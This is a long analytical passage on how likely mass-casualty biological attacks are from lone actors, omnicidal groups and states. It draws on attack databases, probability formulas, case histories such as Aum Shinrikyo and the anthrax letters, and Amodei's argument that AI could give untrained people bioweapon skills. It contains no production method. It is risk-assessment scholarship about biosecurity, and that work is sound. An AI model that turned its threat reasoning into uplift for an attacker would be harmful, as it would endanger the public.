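No non-state biological attack in START's data has killed as many as 100 people. The data cover 35 years, and a short calculation gives the highest rate of such attacks that is still consistent with that record. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

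*e^(−λn)*

Setting this to 5 percent gives λ = 3.0/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 35 years and no attack, the 95 percent upper limit is 3/35, or 0.086 attacks a year, about one every 12 years. If each attack killed a million people, that rate would mean 86,000 expected deaths a year, more than twice the number killed in all 9,101 attacks that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied. The true rate may be far lower, even close to zero, but the absence of attacks alone can't establish that.

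By the same rule, 28 biological attacks without a mass killing rule out a success rate above about 10 percent per attempt, but the true rate could still be several percent. If AI has changed the yearly rate of mass-killing attacks since chatbots became widespread in late 2022, earlier years can't be used to estimate the current rate. Four years without a mass-killing attack give an upper limit of 0.75 a year.

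A few events are enough to estimate a range for how often they occur, instead of only an upper limit. Carus's century of cases includes two groups that wanted to kill large numbers of people with disease, an average of one every 50 years. The 95 percent range runs from one every 14 years to one every 400. Both groups date from after 1970, so counting from that year gives an average of one every 15 years.

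These figures assume a constant rate, but the attacks seem to have clustered. Binder traces the three main surges in CBRN attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43 percent of the attacks happened during an insurgency. The rate in a given decade seems to depend heavily on whether one or two particular organisations exist, so 35 years of data contain much less information than 35 independent years would.

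### Threats and survey answers

Far more people talk about mass death than try to cause it. *Toxic Terror* (2000), Jonathan Tucker's collection of case studies, gives FBI figures of one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. The number of people willing to spread anthrax is unlikely to have grown that fast. Carus found only one clear case in which people who had a biological agent announced it, and people who claimed to have an agent almost never had one. Someone planning an attack has good reason to keep quiet, so threats and attacks come largely from different people.

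Surveys reach the people who never threaten anyone. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux measured a "need for chaos" in the United States and Denmark. They asked people how much they agreed with statements such as that society should be burned to the ground, or that they fantasised about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group could start again. In the 2018 first version of the work, about a quarter of respondents agreed that society should be burned down. The researchers wanted to explain why people share hostile political rumours, and did not offer the scale as a measure of violent intent.

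Survey answers would be a very poor measure of how many people would attempt mass killing. If a quarter of American adults agree with a statement, that is more than 60 million people, yet START's ideological database has 49 CBRN attacks in the United States in 35 years. Agreeing requires no action, and many people probably do it to express anger. Others answer carelessly or as a joke, which makes survey estimates of rare traits unreliable. If one person in a million truly wants mass death and one in a hundred ticks the box by mistake or for fun, there are 10,000 false answers for every true one. A rising score might still mean there are more angry people who could become attackers, but estimating an attempt rate from it would require knowing what fraction of them ever act.

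### The argument from two separate populations

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers an explanation for the rarity of mass killings by disease in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Such killings require both motive and ability, which he argues may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. People who want to kill strangers are often disturbed loners who might manage a school shooting but couldn't build a biological weapon. Few people now have both the motive and the ability, but Amodei fears that AI will give these loners the abilities of a virologist. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has made much the same argument.

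The argument holds even if skill and motive are unrelated, because two rare traits seldom occur in the same person. As an invented example, consider a world of 5 billion adults in which one in a million would try to cause mass death by disease if they could, and 100,000 have the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1.

Now let AI bring the skill within reach of one percent of all adults, whatever their motives. About 50 people would then be both willing and able. The correlation makes a large difference to the risk before AI and almost none afterwards:

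| | Willing and able without AI | Willing and able with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists a tenth as inclined as others | 0.01 | 50 |
| Specialists equally inclined | 0.1 | 50 |
| Specialists ten times as inclined | 1 | 51 |

The AI column depends mostly on how many people are willing to cause mass death and how many of them AI would make able to do it. Evidence about the character of today's virologists doesn't help estimate either number. The correlation between ability and intent matters more if AI helps only people who already have some training, which may happen sooner. Amodei believes that models without safeguards are probably approaching the point where they could take someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of making a bioweapon. In that case, the inclinations of engineers and scientists matter more than those of loners.

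### Educated attackers

Engineers are surprisingly common among violent extremists. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog studied members of violent Islamist groups. Among those from the Muslim world who had been to university and whose subject was known, about 45 percent had studied engineering, several times the expected share. Gambetta and Hertog doubted that the groups had simply recruited engineers for their technical skills, and put more weight on blocked careers and a liking for order and certainty.

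Amodei accepts that many terrorists are relatively well educated, but says this may be a selection effect. If an attack takes high ability, the people who succeed will be able, even if able people are less inclined to try. This reply is logically sound, and it fits the makers of sophisticated weapons. It explains Gambetta and Hertog's finding less well, because they studied members of groups that fought mostly with guns and bombs, and joining such a group doesn't take a degree. Their evidence counts against the idea that technical education and a promising career reliably keep people out of political violence. It doesn't show that engineers want millions of deaths, and even at several times the usual rate, very few engineers join such groups.

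For biological agents, Carus found scientific or medical training in 23 cases and no known expertise in 36. A physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate took part in 16. Even if no perpetrator in the other 121 cases had any training, those 16 would be 9 percent of all 180 cases, far above the share of such people in any population. On this evidence, training and biological crime are positively correlated.

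Opportunity probably explains much of that, since people tend to use the weapons they know. The Japanese physician Mitsuru Suzuki infected at least 66 people with typhoid and dysentery before his arrest in 1966, apparently because he resented how his superiors treated him during his medical training. Such cases show that someone with a doctor's career and discipline can still be malicious, but few of these perpetrators wanted mass death. Untrained people got much less far. They obtained an agent in only six of their 36 cases and used one once, when a prisoner injected a guard with infected blood.

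Binder's database of individual perpetrators is larger but no more conclusive. It covers 541 people who used or tried to use CBRN agents. Education is known for only 148 of them, of whom 105 had at least started university, and journalists are more likely to mention a poisoner's doctorate than the lack of one. Of the 12 lone attackers who each killed five or more people, only one is known to have had an advanced education. That fits Amodei's prediction that people with little skill will carry out killings that require little skill.

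### The anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at the US Army's biodefence institute, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. If the FBI was right, one of the few people with the necessary skill and access committed murder, and his employer failed to stop him. Amodei counts him as a rare exception to the pattern that people with such skills seldom want to kill.

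But the sender probably did not want mass death. He posted the material in envelopes, which kept it from spreading far, and some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin. Amodei says that well-known attackers such as Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo used no contagious agents because they could not make or obtain one. That explanation is incomplete for the letters, because the sender could have killed more people with the material he already had.

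Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people as part of a plan to seize control of Japan. Carus describes its resources as comparable to those of some governments. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, supplied the motive, and his followers supplied much of the skill. Seiichi Endo had trained in virology at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya, who led the chemical work, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The sect was interested in several biological agents, reportedly including Ebola, and tried to spread anthrax over Tokyo from the roof of a building. The attempt caused no known deaths, and Carus found no evidence that Aum had produced any pathogen or toxin. It had more success with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Amodei, the attack killed 14 people and injured hundreds.

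The argument from separate populations doesn't fit cases like this well, because it assumes that one person must have both the motive and the ability. A group can combine one member's motive with another's training. Carus found that small groups generally had a single technical expert whom the others directed or supported. Among the Rajneeshees, a nurse set up the programme and a laboratory technician grew the bacteria. In India in 1933, a man who wanted his brother dead got a doctor to culture the plague bacteria for him. The argument therefore applies mainly to individuals. AI would give a lone attacker roughly what a group gets by recruiting an expert, without the risk that the expert refuses or goes to the police.

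Aum's failure also shows that a biological weapon may take much more than expertise. The sect had Endo, a trained virologist, as well as money, premises and years to work, and it still failed. A lone amateur with an AI adviser no better than Endo might be further from success than Aum was. Amodei argues that the bar is substantially lower now than it was in 1995 and that AI could lower it further. Settling this requires tests of what AI adds, because a single failed programme from thirty years ago isn't enough evidence.

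### Was intent rare, or were the means missing?

This history may mean that hardly anybody wants mass death, in which case AI adds little to the risk from individuals and small groups. Or it may mean that more people want it than the number of attacks suggests, but they lacked the means or never started because they knew they would fail. In that case AI could add a great deal to the risk.

*Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text on non-proliferation, is close to the first view. It points out that few terrorists have considered biological agents, fewer have seriously tried to develop them, and fewer still have tried to use them. It judges the risk of a sophisticated attack with mass deaths to be low. Carus leans towards the second view. He found abundant evidence that some people had wanted to inflict mass casualties but lacked the capability, and he concluded that operational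 difficulties had probably restrained attackers more than moral ones.

If a lack of means were holding back many would-be attackers, attempts should have risen as biology became easier. Amodei says advances in molecular biology have significantly lowered the barrier to making biological weapons, yet attempts fell over roughly the same period. START's count of ideological CBRN events has declined since about 2000 and has not exceeded ten in any year since 2017. Chemical terrorism incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year by 2020–21, according to *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*. This decline contrasts with Carus's view in 2001 that some group was increasingly likely to become able to cause massive casualties with biological agents.

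The decline weakly favours the first reading. The Islamic State lost its territory during those years, and Binder thinks tighter enforcement may explain some of the earlier falls in the number of plots. Cheaper equipment may also have made little difference to people who still didn't know how to use it, and Amodei worries that AI will supply that knowledge.

A more direct test is whether people choose the deadlier weapon when they could have it. The Rajneeshees, who wanted to make local voters too ill to vote, considered the bacterium that causes typhoid but chose a milder one because they thought a typhoid outbreak would attract too much attention. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, had plenty of intelligence and nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him, but he kept to homemade bombs. In both cases, as in that of the anthrax letters, capable people did less harm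 than they probably could have.

Abandoned plots are harder to interpret. Binder found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters gave up, and in 12 of them they went on to plan a conventional attack. A couple in Britain began with ricin in 2016 and turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 dropped a chemical plan, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, failed, and went back to a chemical weapon before the police caught them. The Sydney cell clearly wanted many deaths and tried whatever method seemed feasible, so better help with the chemical plan might have made the cell more dangerous. Other plotters may have switched because a bomb suited their purpose. Carus observes that guns and bombs are probably enough for anyone who wants to kill even several hundred people.

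Amodei considers a version of this point the best objection to his own argument. Even with a capable AI system to guide them, violent people may not want to use disease. It could infect the attacker, it doesn't fit the military fantasies that many of them have, and it's hard to aim at a specific target. An attack might also take months of work, and most disturbed people lack the patience for that. He replies that this is flimsy protection, because ideological terrorists do have patience, as the hijackers of 2001 showed, and it would take only one person or group with both the wish to kill as many people as possible and the ability to do it.

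He also notes that styles of murder spread by imitation. Serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, and no change in technology explains the shift. If mass killing by disease spread in the same way, attempts could stay near zero for years after the means became available and then rise quickly after one widely reported success, so a long period with few attempts would be weak evidence about the future.

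For attacks that kill dozens or a few hundred, the first reading looks closer to the truth, because the means are already available to people without much education and very few use them. For attacks that would kill many thousands, we can't tell which reading is right, because so few people have ever had the means. Suppose 100,000 specialists have had them for 35 years, and Endo is the only one who joined a serious attempt at mass killing. That is one attempt in 3.5 million person-years. If all 5 billion adults had the same means and the same inclination, there would be about 1,400 attempts a year, with a 95 percent range from about 36 to 8,000. This is not a forecast, since the number of specialists is again invented and Endo acted as a member of a sect. But it shows that a very low rate of attempts among the few people with the means is compatible with a large number of willing people elsewhere.

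Better evidence would have to come from the plotters. For each abandoned or failed plot, researchers would need to know how many people the plotters hoped to kill, which weapons they considered, and whether they changed course because something didn't work or because a simpler weapon was good enough. Binder suggests that interviews with imprisoned and released perpetrators could supply some of this information, though they would be expensive and raise ethical problems. He also recommends checking successful conventional attacks for signs that the attackers first explored a CBRN weapon. If many did and gave up because it was too difficult, that would be a strong reason to expect more attempts as AI makes such weapons easier to develop.

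## How much risk comes from individuals who want to end humanity?

An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants to kill all or nearly all of humanity. Few people want mass death, and only a tiny fraction of them are omnicidal. None has come close to succeeding, but they could still account for more expected harm than every other kind of attacker, because a single success would kill billions. A 1 percent chance per century of an attack that kills all 8 billion people averages 800,000 deaths a year, and a chance of one in 10,000 per century still averages 8,000. By comparison, the 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968 that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied killed about 40,000 people in total. Omnicidal actors therefore account for the most expected harm unless their chance of success is extremely small, and researchers disagree about how small it is.

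### Many fingers on the button

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) quotes an early version of this worry from the astronomer Martin Rees. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), Rees imagined a doomsday machine that any one of millions of people could set off independently. One person's irrational act, or even a mistake, could then kill everyone, even if nearly all the others were sane and careful.

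The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the discovery secret for long or stopped people from getting such common materials. He expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and some merely curious people would have destroyed many cities.

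Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Threats of punishment cannot deter all of them, even if every attacker is sure to be caught. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no data for the figure, and it is a share of the population, not a yearly rate of attack.

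The more damage each attack does, the less easy attacks need to be to endanger civilisation. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. If they produce one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to be devastated within a few years. By this he means destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether any such technology is waiting to be discovered, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none is.

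### The formula for many independent actors

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the argument into a formula while trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. Suppose that n people have the means to end civilisation and that each has the same chance p of using them in any given year. The chance that one person does not act in one year is 1 − p. If the n people act independently and nothing changes over time, the chance that nobody acts in T years is

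*(1 − p)^(nT) ≈ e^(−pnT)*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. If there are 10,000 able people, each with a yearly chance of one in a million, then pnT equals 1 over 100 years. The chance of no event in that period is e^(−1), or 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is 63 percent. The median time to the first event is 0.69/(pn), which is 69 years here.

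| Yearly chance that each able person acts | Chance of an event in 100 years, 10,000 able people | Median wait, 10,000 able people | Chance of an event in 100 years, 180,000 able people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 7 years | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 69 years | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 690 years | 83% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 6,900 years | 16% |
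| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 69,000 years | 1.8% |

The larger number of people comes from Sotos, who searched the PubMed index of biomedical papers for work on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. These are people who might learn to use some future technique, and Sotos says far fewer engineer organisms. His model counts a person as able only if they can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it on the necessary scale. By that standard he puts today's number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He thinks a few innovations in biotechnology could quickly raise it to 10,000.

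Nobody has measured p, and the plausible-sounding values in the table give risks ranging from almost none to near certainty. The historical record doesn't narrow the range much. If none of the 100,000 specialists in the earlier invented example tried to end humanity in their 3.5 million person-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit for p of 0.86 in a million. With 10,000 able people, the chance of an event in a century could then be anywhere from zero to 58 percent.

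Showing that p is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion person-years without an attempt, or 300,000 years for a population of 10,000 able people, so waiting for more evidence would not help. Any useful estimate must come indirectly, from studying people who make plans or join movements. Sotos's p includes blunders and faulty design as well as malice. Accidents are not misuse, so the p that matters here is smaller than his.

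Sotos notes that civilisation survives for less time if p varies between people than if everyone had the average value. That is correct when the average is known, but uncertainty about the average has the opposite effect. Putting a single best guess for p into the formula therefore exaggerates the danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that p is one in 100,000 and a 90 percent chance that it is zero. The expected value of p is one in a million, but the chance of an event within a century is only about 10 percent, rather than the 63 percent the formula gives for that value.

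The formula also helps explain Bostrom's surprising claim that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many willing people a new technology would need before it devastated civilisation. If that number is equally likely to fall in any of the three tenfold ranges below the actual number of willing people, halving the actual number prevents devastation in only log10(2)/3, or about 10 percent, of cases. With six ranges, it's 5 percent. In the table, halving p also has little effect in the top row, where the century's risk stays above 99 percent, but it halves the risk in the bottom rows. Reducing the number of willing people is therefore much more useful if the danger is small to begin with. Bostrom allows for something similar in the first years of a new technology, when only the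 staff of certain laboratories could use it and screening them could make a real difference.

### Who wants to end humanity

Torres complained in *Agential Risks* (2016) that researchers had described many technologies that could destroy humanity but had hardly studied the people who might use them, and raised the same issue for a wider audience in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016). In two 2018 papers, Torres proposed asking whether a person would press a button that instantly killed everyone. Most terrorists would not. For example, rebels who want to free their country would gain nothing by killing its people.

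Torres sorts people who might end humanity if they could into four types: religious believers who want to hasten the apocalypse, moral theorists who think suffering makes life not worth continuing, environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without people, and individuals with private grievances or delusions. An example of the last type is Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, who wrote in his diary about wanting to kill mankind. Torres also includes superintelligent machines and hostile extraterrestrials as hypothetical cases, but neither involves human misuse.

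Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism, identify much the same ideologies. They call the religious one cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Their examples include Aum Shinrikyo and the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American far-right Christian militia. According to Torres, the militia's leader, James Ellison, believed that a race war had to come before the return of Christ. Most people with apocalyptic beliefs are content to wait for God or nature to end the world, and only the minority who think they must bring about the end themselves are dangerous.

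Extreme environmentalism has produced the most explicit calls for human extinction. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front describes humanity as a virus or cancer to be removed from the planet, and a contributor to *Earth First! Journal* in 1989 appealed for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions of people. Others in this tradition would stop short of extinction, such as Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to destroy technological civilisation but not humanity.

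Kallenborn and Ackerman's third ideology is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that morality requires reducing suffering above all else. Taken literally, it could favour a painless end to all life. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" who would bring this about. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the doctrine. In 2025 a man who held the related anti-natalist view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence used an ordinary explosive to bomb a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California.

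Most of these examples are only statements. Like the survey answers about burning society down, they don't show who would spend years on a difficult project. The group RISE, which Carus also recorded, is better evidence because its members did more than write. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* recounts that the Chicago group wanted a small number of environmentally conscious revolutionaries to repopulate the Earth after everyone else was dead. The plot collapsed in 1972 after recruits informed on its founders.

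RISE shows that people have adopted this goal and begun to act on it. It also shows that motive limits the choice of weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group hoping to repopulate the planet can't use a method that makes it uninhabitable. Its members would also need a way to survive their own attack, unlike someone who wanted to die with everyone else.

### Kallenborn and Ackerman's three pathways

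Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could cause human extinction or the collapse of global civilisation. These differ in how much skill the attackers need and how much depends on luck.

Terrorists could cause an existential catastrophe directly or provoke others into causing it. An engineered pathogen is the only direct means that seems even plausibly within their reach today. Other possible means include artificial superintelligence and self-replicating nanomachines, but neither exists. An indirect attack would use the weapons of states, for example by deceiving a nuclear power into thinking it was under attack. That would take extraordinary skill and a tense international situation, and the attackers could not rely on leaders to react as planned. Such an attack would also make it harder to compare the risk from different classes of actor, because a small group would start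 the catastrophe with weapons that only states possess.

An existential spoiler is an attack that stops people from averting a catastrophe already under way. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, bombing the launch site of the mission to deflect it might be enough. This takes little skill, but it works only at a time when a single delay would be fatal. Systemic harm is even less direct, and terrorists can cause it without wanting extinction. A large but survivable attack might divert money and attention from other dangers, or lead governments to ban research that would later have helped against a natural pandemic.

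Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that existential harm from terrorism is extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, though possible in theory. A direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, or even one with state support. In *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Ackerman says that some people definitely want to destroy humanity, but that he would not "lose sleep over" it at the moment.

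Their conclusion is an informed judgement, not a measurement. They attach no probability to "extremely unlikely", describe their ranking of the pathways as preliminary and leave a detailed risk assessment to future work. "Extremely unlikely" could mean a chance of one in 10,000 per century, which would be 8,000 expected deaths a year, or one in a billion, which would be less than one expected death a decade. They also limit the forecast to the near and medium term because AI and other technologies might lower the barriers considerably.

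### Can one person do it alone?

In the formula, one able person is enough to end humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman grant that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they find it reassuring that any pathway to extinction they consider is currently much harder for one person than for several working together.

Needing partners greatly reduces the risk if would-be attackers are scattered at random. In the main example, 10,000 able people produce an average of one willing attacker per century. The chance of five or more in a century is 0.4 percent, and they would also have to be active at the same time and find one another. A team can include people without the central expert's skills, which widens the pool of possible partners. But every extra person who learns of the plan might refuse or report it, as happened to RISE.

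Individuals may want the world to end because of depression, trauma or a delusion that nobody else shares. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a group usually needs a shared belief, and that few belief systems could persuade several people to accept the death of everyone they know. Most of the private grievances Torres describes therefore probably couldn't unite a group. But a leader could still deceive people into helping, by telling followers that they were working on a vaccine or by splitting the work among contractors who never saw the whole of it.

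AI affects this risk mainly by substituting for colleagues. Ackerman says that individuals and small groups would need extreme leverage to destroy humanity, and that AI could provide it. The potential attackers would then include all the individuals whom Kallenborn and Ackerman set aside, rather than just the few extremist groups. For this to happen, the AI system would have to do a group's practical work as well as supply its knowledge.

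### Are attempts independent?

Attempts are unlikely to be independent, because people who join the same movement or read the same manifesto influence one another. Suppose the average stays at one attempt per century, but attempts come in bursts of ten, with each burst inspired by a single movement. There is then one burst every thousand years on average, and the chance of at least one attempt in a given century falls from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. Clustering therefore lowers the risk from a weapon that ends civilisation at the first use, but it doesn't change the expected number of cities lost to a weapon that destroys one city at a time.

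Imitation could also raise the average. Amodei fears it in the case of disease, and Bostrom expects it after the first attack on a city. Sotos leaves imitation out of his model because in it the first attack always succeeds and nobody survives to copy it. In reality the first serious attempt might well fail, and a widely reported failure could either inspire others or alert governments in time. We don't know which effect would be larger.

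### Do defences improve as the means spread?

A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts reduces the risk as much as a hundredfold fall in p. In the main example, it would cut the risk over a century from 63 percent to 1 percent. Over longer periods, the risk depends on whether defences improve faster than the means to end humanity spread.

If the number of able people starts at 10,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, the median wait falls from 69 years to about 43. If the number instead stays at 10,000 while better defences reduce the chance of success by 2 percent a year, the expected number of successful attacks over all future time is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the chance that one ever happens is 39 percent. If defences reduce the chance of success by 10 percent a year, the chance of an attack ever succeeding is 9.5 percent. The total risk stays limited as long as defences keep improving faster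 than the threat grows, but approaches certainty if they only keep pace, because the yearly risk then never shrinks.

Sotos expects defences to lag. Unless people are already immune, a society under biological attack has to detect the agent, identify it, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold. Its leaders also have to make the right decisions quickly. A defence that works against one attack may not work against the next, so a succession of short periods of danger could add up to a long one. These are good reasons to doubt that vaccines alone would be enough, but they apply less to general measures such as cleaner indoor air, better masks and early detection, which don't have to be redesigned for every new agent.

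Bostrom argues that because deterrence fails against such people, states would need to monitor everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it was still being prepared. He illustrates this with a compulsory device, worn around the neck, that sends continuous video and sound to an automated monitoring system. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. He acknowledges that it could enable totalitarian rule and does not claim that it would be worth having overall. Kallenborn and Ackerman make the far more modest proposal that a few intelligence and police specialists watch for groups with omnicidal aims.

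### Does a technology of the required kind exist?

All these calculations assume that at least one person has access to a weapon that can end civilisation with a single release. If no such weapon exists, n is zero and the value of p doesn't matter. If there is a one in ten chance that such a weapon becomes available to 10,000 people, the risk in the main example falls from 63 percent to about 6 percent.

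The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving in this direction. Many people say that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking, but he has yet to see data that show such a trend for any of them. Terrorist plots involving chemical and biological weapons have declined since about 2000, which gives his doubts some support. But data on past attacks would give little warning of a sudden breakthrough, which is what worries Bostrom. Hanson also warns that extreme and improbable scenarios are a poor basis for policy.

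Kallenborn and Ackerman report that experts disagree about biological threats. Some think the technical obstacles will persist, especially for non-state groups, while others consider engineered threats nearly certain to appear as methods spread. Traditional microbiology is unlikely to produce a disease that could wipe out humanity. Newer methods might, but much about how genes interact is still unknown. If Montague is right about the cost of testing how a novel agent spreads, very few actors could develop one, and a lone individual could not.

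Even a very deadly biological weapon might not end humanity. In an earlier model that Sotos credits to Cooper (2013), all 10 billion people on a planet have such a weapon, and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in any year. Each attack kills about half the population, which otherwise grows by 2 percent a year. On average, the species lasts 8,000 years before its population falls below 4,000. If the first attack were always final, as Sotos assumes, the same numbers would give a median survival of about six hours. Society would hardly survive the first year of Cooper's model either, since his figures imply about a thousand attacks a year at the start. But the gap between six hours and 8,000 years shows how much an estimate of extinction depends on whether one attack can kill everyone.

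The case for putting omnicidal individuals first is therefore strong if a weapon that needs only one user becomes available to thousands of people, but weak while no such weapon exists. Those who could create one are mostly governments, companies and large laboratories, few of which want to end the world. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) now recommends studying dangerous individuals together with what the researcher Luke Kemp calls "Agents of Doom", the powerful institutions that would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe. These institutions largely determine n by deciding what to build and who gets access to it.

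## Does deterrence make states a smaller risk?

States are the most capable actors, but no state has been confirmed to have tried to start a pandemic. States have far more to lose than a lone attacker, and if deterrence makes their attempts rare enough, they could be a smaller risk than much weaker actors.

A simple model shows what deterrence depends on. Suppose a government compares what it would gain from an attack with what it expects to lose. The attack looks worthwhile if

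*G > q × r × L + B*

Here G is the gain over the best other way of fighting, q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and r is the chance that punishment follows. L is the loss from that punishment, including damage to the state's reputation, and B is the harm the government expects the weapon to do to its own side.

With invented values of G = 10, q = 0.8, r = 0.5, L = 100 and B = 5, the expected loss is 45, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If the government puts its chance of exposure at only 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and the attack becomes worthwhile. A regime that expects to fall anyway might put L at 10, which lowers the expected loss to 9 even though exposure is likely. Trust in a vaccine has less effect in this example, because setting B to zero only lowers the expected loss from 45 to 40. All five values are the government's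 beliefs, so a mistaken government may attack when it would have been better off holding back.

### Retaliation and attribution

A state can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. Radar can show where a missile came from, but an epidemic may begin weeks after a release and look natural. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) discusses the influenza epidemic of 1977, which infected millions of people. Researchers are nearly certain that human action introduced the virus, but they still can't say whether the cause was a live vaccine, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. A government could be tempted to attack if it expected similar doubt about the source. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) includes a covert, deniable attack on a rival's economy among the reasons a state might want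 biological weapons.

International institutions do little to remove the doubt. The United Nations has a procedure for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, but the Secretary-General can start it only when a member state asks. By 2023 the UN had used it three times for chemical weapons and never for biological ones. The World Health Organization would usually be first at an outbreak, but it is strongest on natural disease, and Yassif and colleagues question how far it would go in investigating an attack. They favour a permanent UN team to assess outbreaks of unknown origin, which their own organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has proposed.

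Accusations between governments don't settle the question either. Russia has claimed since 2022 that the United States funded laboratories in Ukraine to develop components of biological weapons, and Ukraine denies this. According to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation, and the Security Council rejected a Russian call for an inquiry that November.

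An attacker may go unpunished even if the victim proves who was responsible. Yassif and colleagues point out that there is no international procedure for holding a state to account after a biological attack. The Security Council did create a body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but the body's mandate lapsed because Russia vetoed its renewal.

These gaps matter less when the victim is a great power and the death toll is enormous. The victim's government would use its own intelligence services, could retaliate without UN approval and might not wait for proof. A state that planned to kill a million Americans could not count on escaping retaliation just because the evidence would not satisfy a court. Weak attribution therefore undermines deterrence most when the attack is smaller or the victim can't hit back. It also increases the risk that a frightened government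 would retaliate against an innocent state after a natural outbreak or an attack by a small group.

A regime facing collapse is harder to deter, since its leaders may expect to die or lose power whatever they do. But collapse doesn't make an attack certain. Nazi Germany had large stocks of nerve agents and never used them in battle, even as the Allied armies closed in. Historians usually give fear of retaliation as one of the main reasons, a fear strengthened by the mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents too.

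War between great powers also weakens deterrence, because the threat of punishment adds little once each side is already doing its worst. As an invented example, suppose that such a war is under way in one year out of 100, and that the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 5 percent in a year of war and one in 100,000 in a year of peace. That averages about one attack every 2,000 years. The war years account for 98 percent of the risk, so even perfect deterrence in peacetime would reduce the total by only 2 percent.

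The chance of such a war can then matter more than anything a government does to strengthen deterrence in peacetime. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could make war more likely. They argue that the Cold War's proxy conflicts stayed limited, sometimes narrowly, because the great powers kept communicating, leaders had hours to make decisions, and each side recognised the other's nuclear red lines. Autonomous weapons could leave leaders less time to decide, and synthetic media could make it harder to trust what the other side says in a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues judge that, as AI advances, more small wars would probably raise the chance of a great-power war. They are much less sure how large the effect would be, and they do not estimate the risk of great-power war.

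### Harm to the attacker's own side

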